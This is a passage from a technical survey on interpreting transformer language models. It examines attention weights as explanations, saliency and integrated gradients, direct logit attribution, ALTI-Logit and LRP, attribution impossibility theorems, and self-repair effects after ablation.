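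All the 2019 experiments used small models with one or two attention layers, mostly on classification. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites evidence that replacing attention weights with random ones barely affects text classifiers, while making the weights equal badly damages translation models. The finding that weights hardly matter may not apply to tasks that depend on attention. A transformer such as Llama-3.1-8B also has 1,024 attention heads, so there is no single set of weights to read.

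### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue philosophically for a more general conclusion. They use James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a cause is something we could change to change the effect. The change must be "surgical", meaning other relevant variables stay fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, we have to hold B fixed to measure A's direct effect on C.

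Grimsley and colleagues argue that no one can change attention in isolation, because it is one part of a network whose variables all depend on one another. The 2019 experiments changed the attention layer but disconnected it from the earlier layers that produce its weights. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention cannot provide any causal explanation, and they recommend non-causal explanations, such as those based on a model's mathematical structure.

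The premise seems wrong even for the experiments they discuss. Jain and Wallace kept every hidden state at its original value, replaced the attention weights and recomputed the output. The output depends only on the hidden states and the weights, so the weights were the only relevant thing that changed. Interventions also normally cut a variable off from its usual causes, as when an experimenter sets a thermostat by hand and overrides whatever would otherwise have set it.

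Changing one attention weight in isolation is hard because the weights normally sum to 1. If three weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, setting the first to zero and rescaling raises the others to 0.67 and 0.33. Without rescaling, the others stay fixed but the weights sum to only 0.3, which never happens in normal use. Experimenters can avoid this problem by treating the whole set of weights as the variable they change.

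In a transformer, changing attention in one layer also changes the inputs to every later layer. Grimsley and colleagues treat such chains as an obstacle, because holding every intermediate variable fixed would block the effect. But the total effect can be measured without holding them fixed. For example, pressing a light switch causes the light to come on, even though it does so through the current in the wire.

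Setting attention by hand in a transformer is an intervention whose effect on the output can be measured. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, remove a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head, then score the original answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, use a similar edit on models that answer questions about images. The masking experiments in *Thought Anchors* block attention to one sentence of reasoning at a time.

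The effect measured by blocking attention depends on which links are blocked. Suppose the model copies information from the local history to the question's tokens, and the final position then reads it from there. Blocking only the link from the final position to the local history would miss this indirect route, but blocking attention to the history everywhere would cut off both the direct and indirect routes. Unlike deletion, blocking attention leaves the prompt at its original length. However, the model had access to all earlier text during training, so the block may still create conditions unlike those it was trained on.

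Grimsley and colleagues are wrong that causal claims about attention are impossible, because an experiment can change a weight and measure the effect of that change. Their warning about reading the weights directly still holds, since observing a large weight in an ordinary run doesn't show what effect that weight had.

### Saliency and suppression

Bastings and Filippova make a practical case against using attention weights as explanations. They think most people who look at them are developers who want to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and that input saliency methods address this directly. These methods score each word by its relation to the final output, so they cover the whole computation from input to prediction. An attention weight describes only one step, and earlier steps may have already mixed the words together.

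Some saliency methods, such as leave-one-out, remove a word. Others multiply the gradient of the output $f_c$ with respect to a word's vector $x_i$ by the vector itself. The product, $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$, estimates how much the actual word contributed to the output, not just how sensitive the output is to it. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, so saving compute is not a strong reason to use attention instead.

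Gradients can be close to zero when the output has leveled off, as a probability does near 0 or 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging over $m$ points between a baseline input $b$, such as all zeros, and the real input:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i).$$

However, the points in between aren't real text, and the scores depend on the baseline. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that removing words can create unfamiliar inputs, and that one score per word can't describe how words work together. Their argument shows that attention is a poor first choice for this purpose, but it doesn't show that saliency scores are always faithful.

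Attention weights also don't show whether a document supports or opposes the answer, because they are never negative. Suppose a model answers "1932" and one of its heads gives 0.6 of its weight to a document that dates the bridge to 1937. The head may be passing on information that lowers the logit of "1932", but the weight could also be 0.6 if the information raised that logit.

Liu and colleagues tested how often explanation weights are misleading. For each input, they removed the item with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. If confidence rose, they counted a violation, because the item had been suppressing the prediction. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item.

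| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to attention weights having no sign. But multiplying each weight by only the size of the gradient with respect to that weight also produces scores without a sign. This reduced violations by about as much as the sign did on two datasets, and by more on AG News. The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so an item that hardly matters could fail about half the time. Some of the violations therefore probably come from high attention weights on unimportant items rather than on items that strongly lower confidence.

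### Attention as a structural equation model

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, give attention a causal reading of another kind. They start from a structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise:

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U.$$

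The matrix $G$ holds the direct effects, $U$ is the noise and $\Lambda$ scales it. As in CAGE's calculation for written reasoning, the inverse $(I-G)^{-1}$ adds up influence along paths of every length. An attention layer computes $Z = AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues match the two equations, so that $A$ corresponds to $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and $V$ to $U$. On this reading, an attention weight measures one token's total effect on another, including effects that pass through other tokens.

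Suppose the first of three tokens affects the second with a weight of 0.5, and the second affects the third with the same weight. The first then affects the third only indirectly, with a weight of 0.25. In the matching attention matrix $A$, with each row rescaled to sum to one, the third token gives 1/7 of its attention to the first token, 2/7 to the second and 4/7 to itself. The 1/7 reflects the indirect effect, though it could be mistaken for a direct link. The covariance matrix $AA^\top$ shows that the first and third tokens are uncorrelated once we account for the second, which is evidence against a direct link. An existing causal discovery algorithm can use many such tests to recover a set of possible causal graphs.

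The method makes the strong assumptions that each training sequence comes from a structural causal model and that each token's final vector identifies that token. The step to $AA^\top$ also requires the value vectors of different tokens to be uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues justify this with the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns the shape of a distribution and doesn't make variables uncorrelated. Two copies of "1932" in a prompt would probably have similar value vectors, so the assumption of uncorrelated vectors looks especially doubtful for repeated evidence.

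Even if all the assumptions hold, the graph describes how the tokens in the input came to be related, not what caused the model's output. Suppose document B copied the bridge's date from document A. The correct graph of the input has an arrow from A to B, but the model's answer may depend only on the date in B.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) extends this interpretation to GPT-style models and tests it on Othello and chess. In one Othello example, the graph inferred from attention correctly links a move to an earlier one that made it possible. The models were also more likely to produce legal moves when their attention encoded a graph with high confidence. This is evidence that attention can reflect the structure of a game. Rohekar and colleagues state that the weights themselves capture only associations, the bottom rung of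 Pearl's ladder of causation.

The 2023 paper adds a procedure for explaining outputs, CLEANN, which uses the graph to search for a small set of tokens whose masking changes the prediction. On 60-token movie reviews, it needed an average of 3.5 tokens, compared with 13.1 for a search guided by attention weights alone. The graph seems useful for choosing which tokens to try, but the evidence that they caused the prediction comes from masking them.

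### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights could help predict, with little computation, what would happen if someone removed a source, even if they aren't explanations in their own right. In the ContextCite experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a simple baseline that averages the attention to each token over all heads and layers, then sums the results for each source. It came close to ContextCite on some models but was very inaccurate on others. In the 2025 study, it again did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini.

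*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a word with cases in which it used the word anyway. When the pull toward the word was strong, the average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.012 in the successes and 0.011 in the failures. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. A few heads that affect the behavior could still have differed without moving these averages much. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in 36 matched cases, that the intervention receiving the most attention had no effect on behavior.

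Suppose one attention head copies dates and puts 0.8 of its weight on the local history and 0.1 on another document. A second head does something unrelated and puts 0.1 on the local history and 0.9 on the other document. Averaging the two heads gives the local history 0.45 and the other document 0.5, so the wrong document ranks first. Counting only the head that copies dates puts the local history far ahead.

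The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, learns how much to count each head. Its score for source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to all the tokens of the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt. To learn them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and blocked random halves of the sources 32 times in each. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original answer.

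Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would use for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the context about as well as a separate model fitted to many deletions for each answer, and better than gradients or average attention. It also worked on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Coefficients learned from general instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, so the useful heads seem to be mostly the same across tasks.

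*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also learns its attributions, but for internal components such as attention heads and neurons rather than for sources in the context.

Unlike LoDIT's label logits, AT2's scores are tied to interventions, because AT2 is trained on the measured effects of removing parts of the context. But its tests use the same kind of removal as its training, and its scores are additive. If the only useful head had a coefficient of 5 and gave 0.4 of its weight to each of two documents that both date the bridge to 1932, AT2 would predict that removing either one lowers the log-odds by 2, although the remaining copy might keep the answer just as likely. If the second document instead gave 1937, the same weights would produce the same scores, even though one document supports the answer and the other opposes it. Other heads might separate these cases, but each head's coefficient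 stays the same whatever the document says.

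## Splitting the answer's logit into contributions from the context

Direct logit attribution projects each component's output onto the answer's row of the output matrix, which splits the logit into positive and negative contributions. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a document raises or lowers the logit of "1932". Both methods use only the run that produced the answer.

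### The logit as a sum

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream. At the final position, after the last layer, the stream is therefore

$$x = e + \sum_k o_k + \sum_l m_l,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the final token (the vector the model starts with), $o_k$ is the output of attention head $k$ and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$. Most current models then divide $x$ by its root mean square $\rho$ and multiply each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. This gives the vector $h$ that the output matrix turns into logits. If $w = \gamma \odot (W_y - W_r)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, the margin of answer $y$ over rival $r$ is

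$$\ell_y - \ell_r = \frac{1}{\rho}\Bigl(w^\top e + \sum_k w^\top o_k + \sum_l w^\top m_l\Bigr).$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) splits a single logit instead of a margin, after subtracting the average logit.

The terms must add up exactly to the model's margin, so researchers can check their software by comparing the two. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the total differed from the margin by an average of 0.045 for Qwen3-4B and 0.048 for SmolLM3-3B, probably because of low-precision arithmetic. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the total exceeds a margin of 4.31 by 0.04.

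### Contributions from each position

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so we can divide its contribution further. For a head with output matrix $O$, position $j$ contributes

$$c_j = \frac{a_{Tj}\; w^\top O v_j}{\rho},$$

where $T$ is the final position, $a_{Tj}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is the value vector.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and $w/\rho$ is $(1, -1)$. Just before the model writes the year, one head attends to three positions.

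| Position | Attention weight | Transformed value $Ov_j$ | Projection | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| "1932" in the local history | 0.3 | (5, 1) | 4 | +1.2 |
| "1937" in another document | 0.2 | (1, 4) | −3 | −0.6 |

The head contributes 0.6 in total. If the margin is 2, the other components contribute the remaining 1.4. The first token has the largest attention weight but contributes nothing, which is common in practice. Gao and Gao found that heads with nothing relevant to copy put most of their attention on the first token. The document that gives 1937 gets a negative score.

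A document's score is the sum of these terms over its tokens and all heads and layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) and *Who is In Charge?* (2025) use such sums to compare two parts of a prompt.

### What the sum leaves out

The contributions add up exactly to the margin, but they don't predict how it would respond to a change. If we block the head's attention to "1932" and rescale the other two weights to sum to one, the weights become 0.71 and 0.29, and the head's contribution falls from 0.6 to −0.86. The drop is 1.46 rather than 1.2 because the head now attends more to "1937".

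Removing a component can also change the scale $\rho$. Suppose $w^\top x$ is 8 and $\rho$ is 4, so the margin is 2, and one component supplies 4 of the 8. Its direct contribution is 4/4 = 1. But if removing its output also lowers $\rho$ to 3.2, the margin falls by only 0.75, to 4/3.2 = 1.25. This may be a minor problem in practice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed sentences from prompts with yes-or-no questions and found that this rescaling had small effects. A change in $\rho$ also multiplies every logit by the same factor, so by itself it can't change the greedy answer.

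A larger omission is influence that passes through later layers. Gao and Gao studied prompts that label example sentences with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, upper-layer heads that they call readers find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels to the final position. With twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68. Attention in the readers' layers contributed only 0.14 directly, while attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66.

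To measure the readers' total effect, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differed in the class of one example sentence. On prompts with six examples and rare words as labels, this change lowered the margin by 1.80. Transferring the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt to the original lowered it by 1.08. When they also kept the inputs to the last six layers at their original values, the drop was only 0.39. About a third of the readers' effect thus reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later heads and feed-forward networks. The share varies by model, and in Llama-3.2-3B, fixing the later layers' inputs did not reduce the readers' effect at all.

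Per-position contributions also take the attention weights as given. In a related experiment, Gao and Gao changed an example sentence but kept its label, which lowered the margin by 2.87. Most of the effect came through the keys at the label positions, which a head compares with its query to set the attention weights. The value vectors carried the label itself. Direct logit attribution would credit the label "foo", although the reader heads attended to it because of the sentence before it. Similarly, if the words "official record" in the local history lead a head to attend to "1932" rather than "1937", those words may get no credit.

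The vector at a position can also contain information from elsewhere, including the model's weights. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attended mainly to "Colosseum" and raised the logit of "Italy". Others attended mainly to "country" and raised the logits of many countries, and a third group did both. The prompt doesn't mention Italy, so the contribution from "Colosseum" relied on a fact the model had learned in training. A document that names our bridge but gives no date could therefore get a positive score for "1932". Chughtai and colleagues warn that splitting contributions by position may mislead in long contexts, where models move information between tokens.

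Later components can also erase what a head wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports a head whose direct contribution stayed large even when unrelated text replaced its input.

Gao and Gao call the decomposition an accounting identity and say that it does not test faithfulness.

### Tracing mixed information back to the input

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method meant to correct for the mixing of information between positions. It first computes how much each position's vector adds to the logit through attention in each layer, as above. It then estimates what share of each vector came from each input token.

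To do this, it treats each vector as a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below, with weights that sum to one. Multiplying the tables of weights for successive layers gives $m_{js}$, the share of input token $s$ in the vector at position $j$. If position $j$ adds $\Delta_j$ to the logit in some layer, token $s$ receives

$$\Delta_s = \sum_j m_{js}\,\Delta_j$$

for that layer, and the final score adds up the layers. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

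These shares describe what a vector is made of, but the next head may use only part of it. Suppose the vector at the word "opened" is 90% "opened" and 10% "1932", and a later head uses only the year. If that adds 2 to the logit, ALTI-Logit credits "1932" with only 0.2. The method also treats the attention weights as constants. It doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions at the final position back to the input, so the token scores don't sum to the whole logit.

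Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences where grammar or context determines the next word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, "report" requires "has" rather than "have". They ranked the earlier words by their contribution to the margin between the two options and averaged the reciprocal of the deciding word's rank, so a method that always ranks it first scores 1. The table shows some results for GPT-2 XL. "No mixing" is the same method without the tracing step, and erasure removes one word at a time.

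| Deciding word | ALTI-Logit | No mixing | Erasure | Size of gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, about 4 tokens before the verb | 0.945 | 0.873 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.477 | 0.510 |
| Subject, about 16 tokens before the verb | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Name of the person receiving something | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.643 | 0.829 | 0.131 | 0.239 |
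| "This" or "these" just before a noun | 0.539 | 0.655 | 0.326 | 0.255 | 0.486 | 0.465 |
| "Even", which rules out "ever" | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.820 | 0.586 | 0.594 |

Tracing the mixing helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction, which is encouraging for long prompts. It made the results worse when that word came directly before the prediction. Gradient size did best on two of the fourteen sets of sentences.

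The test assumes that the model relied on the word that decides the grammar. Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets because the model could have relied on a word such as "many" instead of the noun. Erasure did worse than random on "this" and "these", which could mean that deleting the word damaged the sentence or that the model used another cue. The test counts either case as an error by erasure. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using their method for debugging alongside other tools, not as a definitive explanation.

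They also applied the method, without the tracing step, to translation, where people had marked which source word matches each translated word. For a model trained on German and English, its error rate was 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights. For a larger multilingual model, the rates were 27.3% and 96.4%. Including the value vectors and their effect on the logit therefore seems to be much more accurate than using the weights alone.

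Li and colleagues compared methods on retrieved documents and found that deleting sentences was better at finding the marked evidence than ALTI-Logit, the logit-based method they tested.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the logit and passes it backward one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Unlike ALTI-Logit, LRP continues through the feed-forward networks, but both methods treat the attention weights as constants.

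A variant called AttnLRP splits the credit for each product equally between the attention weight and the value. In our example, "1932" contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the weight and the value each get 0.6. AttnLRP then passes the weight's half back to the queries and keys, so the words "official record" could now receive credit. But the equal split is a rule of the method and doesn't measure how much either factor mattered.

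### Reading the layers in between

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lens shows where in the network the answer becomes visible, while direct logit attribution shows which components contribute to its logit.

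Li and colleagues applied the lens to Qwen2-1.5B as it wrote "A mosquito has two wings." In the later layers, the most probable tokens included first the Chinese words for "has" and "wings" and then the English ones.

Early layers may represent information in a form that doesn't suit the output matrix. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore applies a simple transformation to the stream before applying the output matrix. Each layer has its own transformation, trained so that the result predicts the model's final output. With either lens, seeing "1932" in layer 20 doesn't show whether later layers used it or which document it came from.

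### Dividing a logit with gradients

The gradient methods in the previous section score the input directly, without following separate components. Gradient × input accounts for every route through the network, including those through the attention weights, but it holds only for very small changes to the input. Arras and colleagues point out that gradients explain how the logit responds to such changes, not the logit itself.

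The difference matters for repeated evidence. Return to documents A and B, either of which is enough to raise the margin from −1 to 2. Suppose, artificially, that we could turn each document's strength up or down between 0 and 1, with the margin equal to

$$f(s_A, s_B) = -1 + 3\min(s_A + s_B,\ 1).$$

When both documents are at full strength, slightly weakening one doesn't change the margin, so gradient × input gives both documents zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline where both strengths are 0, raises the two strengths together. The margin rises until each strength reaches 0.5 and then stays at 2. Each document's gradient is 3 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second half, so each document gets the average, 1.5, which is also its Shapley value.

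These scores sum to 3, the difference between the margin at the input and the margin at the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always sum to this difference, apart from a small error from using a limited number of steps. If the baseline were a neutral text with a margin of 1, the scores would sum to only 1.

Recent work on internal components also shows that averaging the gradients can make a large difference. *Matryoshka attribution* tests how well the highest-ranked attention heads and feed-forward networks reproduce the model's behavior. On addition problems, gradient × input scored 0.14, integrated gradients 1.20 and the paper's own learned method 1.89, where higher is better.

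### Tests against removal

A direct way to test these scores is to remove the parts of the input they rank highest. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) collected 60 cases in which a model had written a wrong token, such as a comma in a travel itinerary that was supposed to have none. It masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model no longer preferred the error. AttnLRP and another form of LRP succeeded in every case, and plain gradients in 96.7%, after masking an average of 3.7 tokens. This difference of two cases out of 60 is weak evidence that LRP is more faithful.

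*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* tested integrated gradients on edits to the residual stream as part of its work on unacknowledged suggestions. The researchers trained a module whose edits made the model behave as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They scored each token's edit with integrated gradients, then removed edits one at a time and measured the effect. Over ten edits per response, the median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

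The scores predicted the effect of removing an edit moderately well, and better than size did. But five of the ten edits had the largest scores and the other five were chosen at random, so a method could get a fairly high correlation just by separating the two groups. Removing an edit also differs from removing a document, so the result may not hold for documents.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests of this kind keep more of the input for one method than for another. The first method may then score higher simply because the model has more text to work with. The paper proposes keeping the same share of the input for every method.

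### When scores that add up are no better than guessing

Integrated gradients assigns scores that add up to the whole change in the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property can make scores uninformative about how a model responds to changes near the actual input.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output on the input minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

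The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighborhood in question. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that neighborhood with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the second condition.

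Suppose a user wants to use the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behavior in the neighborhood, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both measures, and always giving the same answer gets 1 on one and 0 on the other. No test based only on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

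An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose three models each take one input between 0 and 1, where the actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each model's margin changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | Margin at 0 | Margin at 0.5 | Margin at 1 | Score | Effect of lowering the input slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Margin falls |
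| Second | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Margin rises |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | Margin falls |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in the margin as the feature goes from 0 to 1. The first two models get the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small change. The first and third get different scores because they differ at the baseline, even though they behave identically between 0.5 and 1.

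The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores could still be useful for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple polynomials with randomly chosen coefficients. For suitable baselines, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the experiments used language models.

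The score in the table correctly gives the effect of moving the input all the way to the baseline. This is closer to what we ask about a document, which is either in the prompt or not, and the theorem doesn't directly cover features with only two values. But with more than one document, scores that add up to the total change don't necessarily give the effect of removing one document. Integrated gradients gives A and B 1.5 each when either document alone is enough to produce the full margin, and it would also give them 1.5 each if each independently added 1.5 to the margin. Removing A would leave the margin unchanged in the first case and lower it by 1.5 in the second.

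The theorem also doesn't apply to direct logit attribution, whose terms sum to the logit itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. But the method has the same basic weakness, since a correct total doesn't determine what would happen after a change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model then can't also be stable across models, unless it leaves some features unranked. This matters less for context attribution, which usually explains a single fixed model, than for using one model's scores to explain another.

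The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the scores describe it correctly. If the question concerns only a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient is enough to answer it. Knowing more about the model can also help if it rules out enough of the alternatives.

The most general solution is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output changes no faster than the input, and ask whether changing the input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, their formula implies that five random trials detect such a sensitivity at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changed together, it takes about 20,000 trials. Removing one whole document is much simpler because there is only one change to test, so a single extra run measures its effect on the margin.

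## When internal contributions cancel or compensate

Suppose an attention head copies "1932" from the local history and adds 3 to the margin of "1932" over "1937". A later component reads the head's output and subtracts 2 from the margin in response. If we ablate the head by deleting its output, the later component no longer subtracts 2, so the margin falls by only 1, even though direct logit attribution credits the head with 3.

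Both figures are correct. The 3 is the head's direct effect, and the 1 is its total effect, which includes the later component's response. If the later component subtracted 2 regardless of the head's output, ablating the head would also give 3.

The later component might instead contribute nothing in the ordinary run and copy the year only when the first head does not, adding 2. Direct attribution would still give the first head 3, and ablation would still give it 1. Researchers call the first case erasure and this one backup, and they use "self-repair" for any response that makes up for a deleted component.

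### Heads that erase earlier output

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers. To follow a head's output $b$ through the network, they computed how much of it remained in a later vector $a$:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

This projection ratio is 1 if the head's whole output is still in the residual stream and 0 if none of it is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they typically erased about 91% of its output.

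To check that these six heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the stream only where the six compute their value vectors. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading the first head's output.

They then used direct logit attribution on the margin between the model's two most probable tokens. The contributions of the first head and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. At that rate, a direct contribution of 3 would be reduced to about 1.2.

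In one of four test prompts, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and according to direct attribution, the first head favors "bottom" over "top". But the head made about the same contribution when its input came from 300 unrelated texts, so it can't explain why the model chose "bottom" in this particular prompt. Changing the input greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that also had large ones. The test measured only direct contributions and didn't delete the head to see whether the answer changed. It also covered only one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels a constant push toward one token, and checking the result with activation patching.

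### Compensation after a knockout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already found both erasure and backup in a much larger model. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

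In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers also tended to lower the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less after an ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and had been proposed as the reason models learn to compensate.

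One kind of erasure matters especially for answers copied from documents. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's logit when earlier layers already predict that token and it appears earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". With everything except this behavior removed, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

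They also tested the head on indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence names two people and says one of them gave something away, and the model must name the other. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name. When they ablated all three, two copy-suppression heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads that had contributed little before the ablation began to support the right name by a different mechanism.

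Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to ordinary text. They ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta \text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If we apply the formula to the margin in the opening example, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

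Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. The final rescaling step caused part of the self-repair, because it amplifies whatever remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that this rescaling made up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

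A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer also opposed the head in the ordinary run and opposed it less after the ablation. In over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed with the text. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they studied. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

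### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares a component's normal output with one replacement, so it can't show how the rest of the network responds to values in between. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu changed the signal gradually. They asked four models, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the difference between the average logits of the correct and incorrect verdicts, counting several spellings of "true" and "false".

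In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried much of the difference between true and false statements. Giving these core neurons the activations they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total margin. Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to values between and beyond those two activations. If a core neuron has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, a dose $\lambda$ sets it to

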